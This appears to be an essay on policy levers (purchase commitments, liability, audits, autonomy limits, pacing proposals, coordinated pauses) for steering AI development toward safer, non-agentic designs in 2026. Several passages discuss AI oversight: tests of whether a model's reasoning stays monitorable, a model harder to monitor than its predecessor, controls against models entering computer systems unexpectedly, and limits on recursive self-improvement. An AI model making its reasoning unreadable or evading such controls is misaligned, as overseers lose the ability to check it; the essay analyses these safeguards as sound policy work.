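Under a purchase commitment, a funder pays only when somebody uses the product. In 2009 several governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to paying extra for vaccines against pneumococcal disease, provided that the vaccines met a published specification and poor countries wanted them. This gave manufacturers a reason to build enough capacity. A health ministry could similarly promise $100,000 to each of the first 1,000 hospitals that adopted a drug-design system with no ability to act on the outside world. The ministry would pay nothing if no hospital adopted the system. If all 1,000 did, it would pay $100 million, and some company would have a working business selling such systems.

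The vaccine commitment worked for products already late in development. For a design like Scientist AI, whose developers don't yet know whether it works at scale, a promise of future sales would probably come too early. Grants suit that stage better, and purchases can follow once the design is known to work at scale.

### Liability and audits

Liability makes a developer pay for harm its system causes, which gives it a financial reason to choose a safer design. If an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing $50 million of damage, its expected liability is $1 million a year. For a predictor with a 0.2% chance of causing the same damage, the figure is $100,000. The predictor would then be more profitable even if its weaker performance lost the developer almost $900,000 a year in revenue.

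Whether liability pushes developers toward safer AI designs depends on the legal standard. Under a rule of reasonable care, a developer that takes the usual precautions may owe nothing, even if the design itself is unnecessarily dangerous. But courts in many US states ask whether the maker of a harmful product could have used a reasonable alternative design. Under that test, one working example of a safer system would increase the legal risk for everyone who sold the more dangerous kind. Public research could produce that example, and liability would give developers a reason to adopt the safer design. American courts have not settled whether an AI system counts as a product. The European Union has settled the question through a directive that treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

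Liability works badly for the largest harms. A company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for a $20 trillion disaster, so the threat of a lawsuit leads it to consider at most a twentieth of the loss. If the disaster killed the people who might sue, the company would consider even less. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as wanting regulation as well as liability because neither is enough alone, and agrees.

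Audits have a different limitation, which is that an auditor compares a company with a standard and so can favour a safer design only if the standard mentions design. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety plan will approve a well-documented general agent. The auditor could raise Kletz's question by asking, for example, why the agent needs an account with no spending limit. Mowshowitz doubts that written risk assessments would be hard to game. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's transparency law, SB 53, and kept another as its real policy.

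### Limits on computing power or autonomy

A cap on computing power would have the same fault as a tax on it, but worse, because a developer of sparse models could not pay to exceed it. Amodei also prefers other limits. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he wants a qualified agency to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, but he doesn't propose values for the thresholds.

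Limits on autonomy affect design more directly. If a law required a person to approve every purchase above $1,000, an agent that orders chemicals would lose some of its advantage over a predictor that recommends them. Developers would still sell agents, but for some jobs an agent would be more hazardous than a predictor without being much faster. The limit would be easiest to enforce where a bank or supplier already checks who is placing an order, and hard to enforce inside a company that runs agents on its own computers.

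Amodei's proposed speed limit on AI that builds AI is partly a limit of this kind. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) gives five principles for a law, one of which is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next one. Safety work would be exempt.

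The exemption for safety research could matter more for steering than the wait does. During those two or three months, the best available model could work on safety but not on a more capable agent. Someone would have to decide which work counts as safety research. Building a large Scientist AI would qualify, but it would also produce a more capable system. A regulator that classed it as capability research would hold back Scientist AI along with the agents it is meant to replace.

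### Choices by the leading companies

The leading companies could try another design without anyone's permission. They already have the chips, data and staff, and could pay for the kind of large trial that Kletz wanted from the chemical industry.

Amodei describes how one company can influence others without a law. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says the other companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. This sounds plausible for practices that recruits can see and rivals can copy cheaply, but less so for a new training objective that costs billions and might fail. Mowshowitz adds that leading a "race to the top" also means racing to build more powerful systems.

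Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and monitoring, with more than 100 to follow. It also reports that smaller-scale research continues and will offset some of the delay. The company is using the time to make the same kind of model safer and harder to steal. That may well be worth doing, but the published parts of the plan don't include building a different kind of system.

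OpenAI came closer to rewarding a particular design in *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay published the same day. It proposes that companies show they have sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds, set using perplexity alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

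Perplexity alone doesn't distinguish a predictor from an agent. A disinterested predictor might reach the threshold first, because it only predicts. But OpenAI wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor the model. A company that made its model's reasoning harder to read would then risk having to stop, which would give companies a financial reason to keep reasoning readable. OpenAI's Astra was harder to monitor than the model before it, so the test could constrain OpenAI too. Much depends on who judges the results, and OpenAI concedes that applying the standards will involve some judgment.

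### What the measures of 2026 would change

Most of the year's proposals aim to gain time. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. It doesn't call for anyone to slow down yet. Amodei (2026) went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing evaluators embedded in each company, coordination among democracies, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous agents, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

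That argument assumes people will use the time to make current designs safer. The two years would also help LawZero catch up, whether or not Amodei intended that.

It is uncertain how long these measures would delay AI development. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary wait of 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this almost unspeakably inadequate. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of self-improvement from the capabilities he fears. The voluntary waits would then total 84 days. The legal wait of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, though the actual delay would be shorter because other research would continue.

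Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. A ban would favour limited systems if it defined superintelligence as a broad ability to act alone, but if it covered any system that outperformed people at a task, it could also forbid a system that is excellent at predicting molecules.

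Several other measures mostly produce information or set up procedures. They neither slow development much nor favour a safer design.

- Under the voluntary White House accord of September, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal monitoring team by 31 December 2026. They will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Their internal controls are supposed to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, which is an added safeguard.
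- Illinois passed SB 315 in 2026, bringing outside audits into state law. Amodei classes it with the transparency laws of California and New York and now wants binding rules like those for aircraft.
- Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, impose fines and, in serious cases, restrict a model or order its withdrawal. Training with more than 10²⁵ operations normally brings extra duties, but it does not determine what kind of system a company may build.
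- The United States and China have agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. It might limit the damage after something goes wrong, and the talks around it could one day lead to a joint slowdown.

Of these powers, the Commission's power to restrict a model is the most likely to redirect AI development. If the Commission restricted a general agent but not a limited system from the same company, other developers would notice the difference in treatment.

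Only two of the measures clearly favour a safer design. The grant to LawZero does so directly. OpenAI's monitoring test, which is still only a proposal, would do so if other companies or a government adopted it.

### Who would choose, and whom the choice would serve

Officials may back the wrong design, as Japan's ministry did with the Fifth Generation computers and Milton Shaw did with the breeder reactor. The usual remedy is to support several designs and specify the hazard to remove, leaving engineers to choose the method. If five approaches each had an independent 20% chance of working, there would be about a 67% chance that at least one would work. A funder can also set early tests and stop funding approaches that fail them.

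This helps less if everyone has overlooked the same hazard, as Midgley's contemporaries did with Freon. But companies also choose designs, with far more money, so a government that funds nothing accepts their choice.

Cautious developers may also lose to careless ones. OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) notes that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, shortly before Anthropic announced its delay. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter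 of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

Companies could agree to pause development together. Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, propose that when one company's model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, the others also pause related work and resume only after putting precautions in place. The four biggest laboratories showed some appetite for acting jointly in September, when they endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But agreements among competitors can break antitrust law, so Amodei thinks some would need government support. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, list President Trump's opposition, foreign competition and profit among the obstacles.

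A careful company could adopt a safer design with a small alignment tax and keep most of its lead, so such a design needs less agreement among rivals. If the tax is large, the objection holds until a law or treaty binds the rivals too.

A third worry is that whoever controls the direction of AI would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker's report that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could shut it down. Under Amodei's plan, a decision to block a model would have to follow a defined administrative process. That offers some protection, but officials who captured the agency would also control the process. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues for giving the authority to certify dangerous systems to a body with wider legitimacy than one group of countries,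 with the United Nations working alongside regional organisations. Such a body would be harder for one government to capture but slower to act.

The methods differ in how much power they concentrate. An agency that can forbid a design has a veto over everyone, while a ministry that pays for an alternative leaves other ministries free to pay for different ones. This is a reason to begin with grants and purchases and to keep prohibitions for hazards they can't address. It also helps to separate the people who write a standard from those who test against it. Power would still be concentrated without public control, since a handful of companies now make most of these decisions.

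Finally, companies may use safety to protect themselves from competition. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that Amodei wants rules that would rely on evaluators with financial and personal ties to Anthropic. The piece assumes bad faith throughout, but it identifies a real conflict of interest. A law could reduce that conflict by having a public agency assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fee. Amodei would apply his rules only to frontier companies, which would spare small firms the expense. Le Pogam thinks this makes matters worse, because the rules would cover only companies with enough lawyers to shape them, and those companies could then shut out new competitors.

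A company can profit from a rule that is also right. In 1986 DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came out in favour of international limits on them. It stood to gain from selling the replacements, but the limits also protected the ozone layer. So it seems better to judge a rule by what a newcomer would have to do to comply than by who profits from it. Requiring a 200-person safety department favours the companies that already have one. Lighter review for systems with no bank account, no network access and no ability to run their own code would favour anyone who could build something useful under those restrictions, and that could easily be a small firm.
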